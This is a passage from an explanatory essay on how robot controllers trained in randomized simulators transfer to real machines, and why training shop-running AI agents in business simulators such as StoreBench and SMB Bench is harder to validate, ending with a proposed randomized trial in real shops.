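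Varying the simulation worked because engineers already knew most of the rules. The laws of motion are the same in the simulator and the laboratory, so engineers are mostly uncertain about quantities such as friction, weight and delay, and they can choose a range for each that is wide enough to include the real value. Where the equations were poor, engineers could use measurements instead. Researchers at ETH Zurich recorded how the motors of a four-legged robot responded to commands, trained a small neural network on the recordings and added it to their simulator. The controller they trained in that simulator then worked on the real robot.

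Testing a robot is also quick. If a robot hand drops the cube, an engineer can put it back and try again within a minute, then correct the simulator the same day. The cube's behaviour doesn't depend on earlier attempts or on what the robot is about to do.

Parts of a shop resemble this. An owner can measure delivery times, spoilage and the share of faulty goods, and a builder can vary them. Customers' reactions to a new pricing strategy are different, because the builder may have the wrong rule for them, and varying the numbers won't correct it. A rival's response to a price cut or a minister's response to an offer is even harder to model, because it depends on what the rival or minister expects the agent to do next.

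The training studies on StoreBench, SMB Bench and Jeong and Yoon's generated companies all end with simulated tests. A direct test would train one copy of a model in a simulator, then assign the trained and untrained copies at random to real shops. If the effect of training and the role of luck were similar to those in SMB Bench, the earlier estimate implies at least 55 shops for each copy over one quarter, or 110 in all. That is too many for a start-up with one shop and one café, but not for a company such as Shopify, which already had 50 suitable shops for its study of simulated shoppers. The test could begin with a single duty, such as reordering stock, with each owner approving the orders. It would show whether practice in a simulator improves real orders, but not whether an agent could manage the whole shop.
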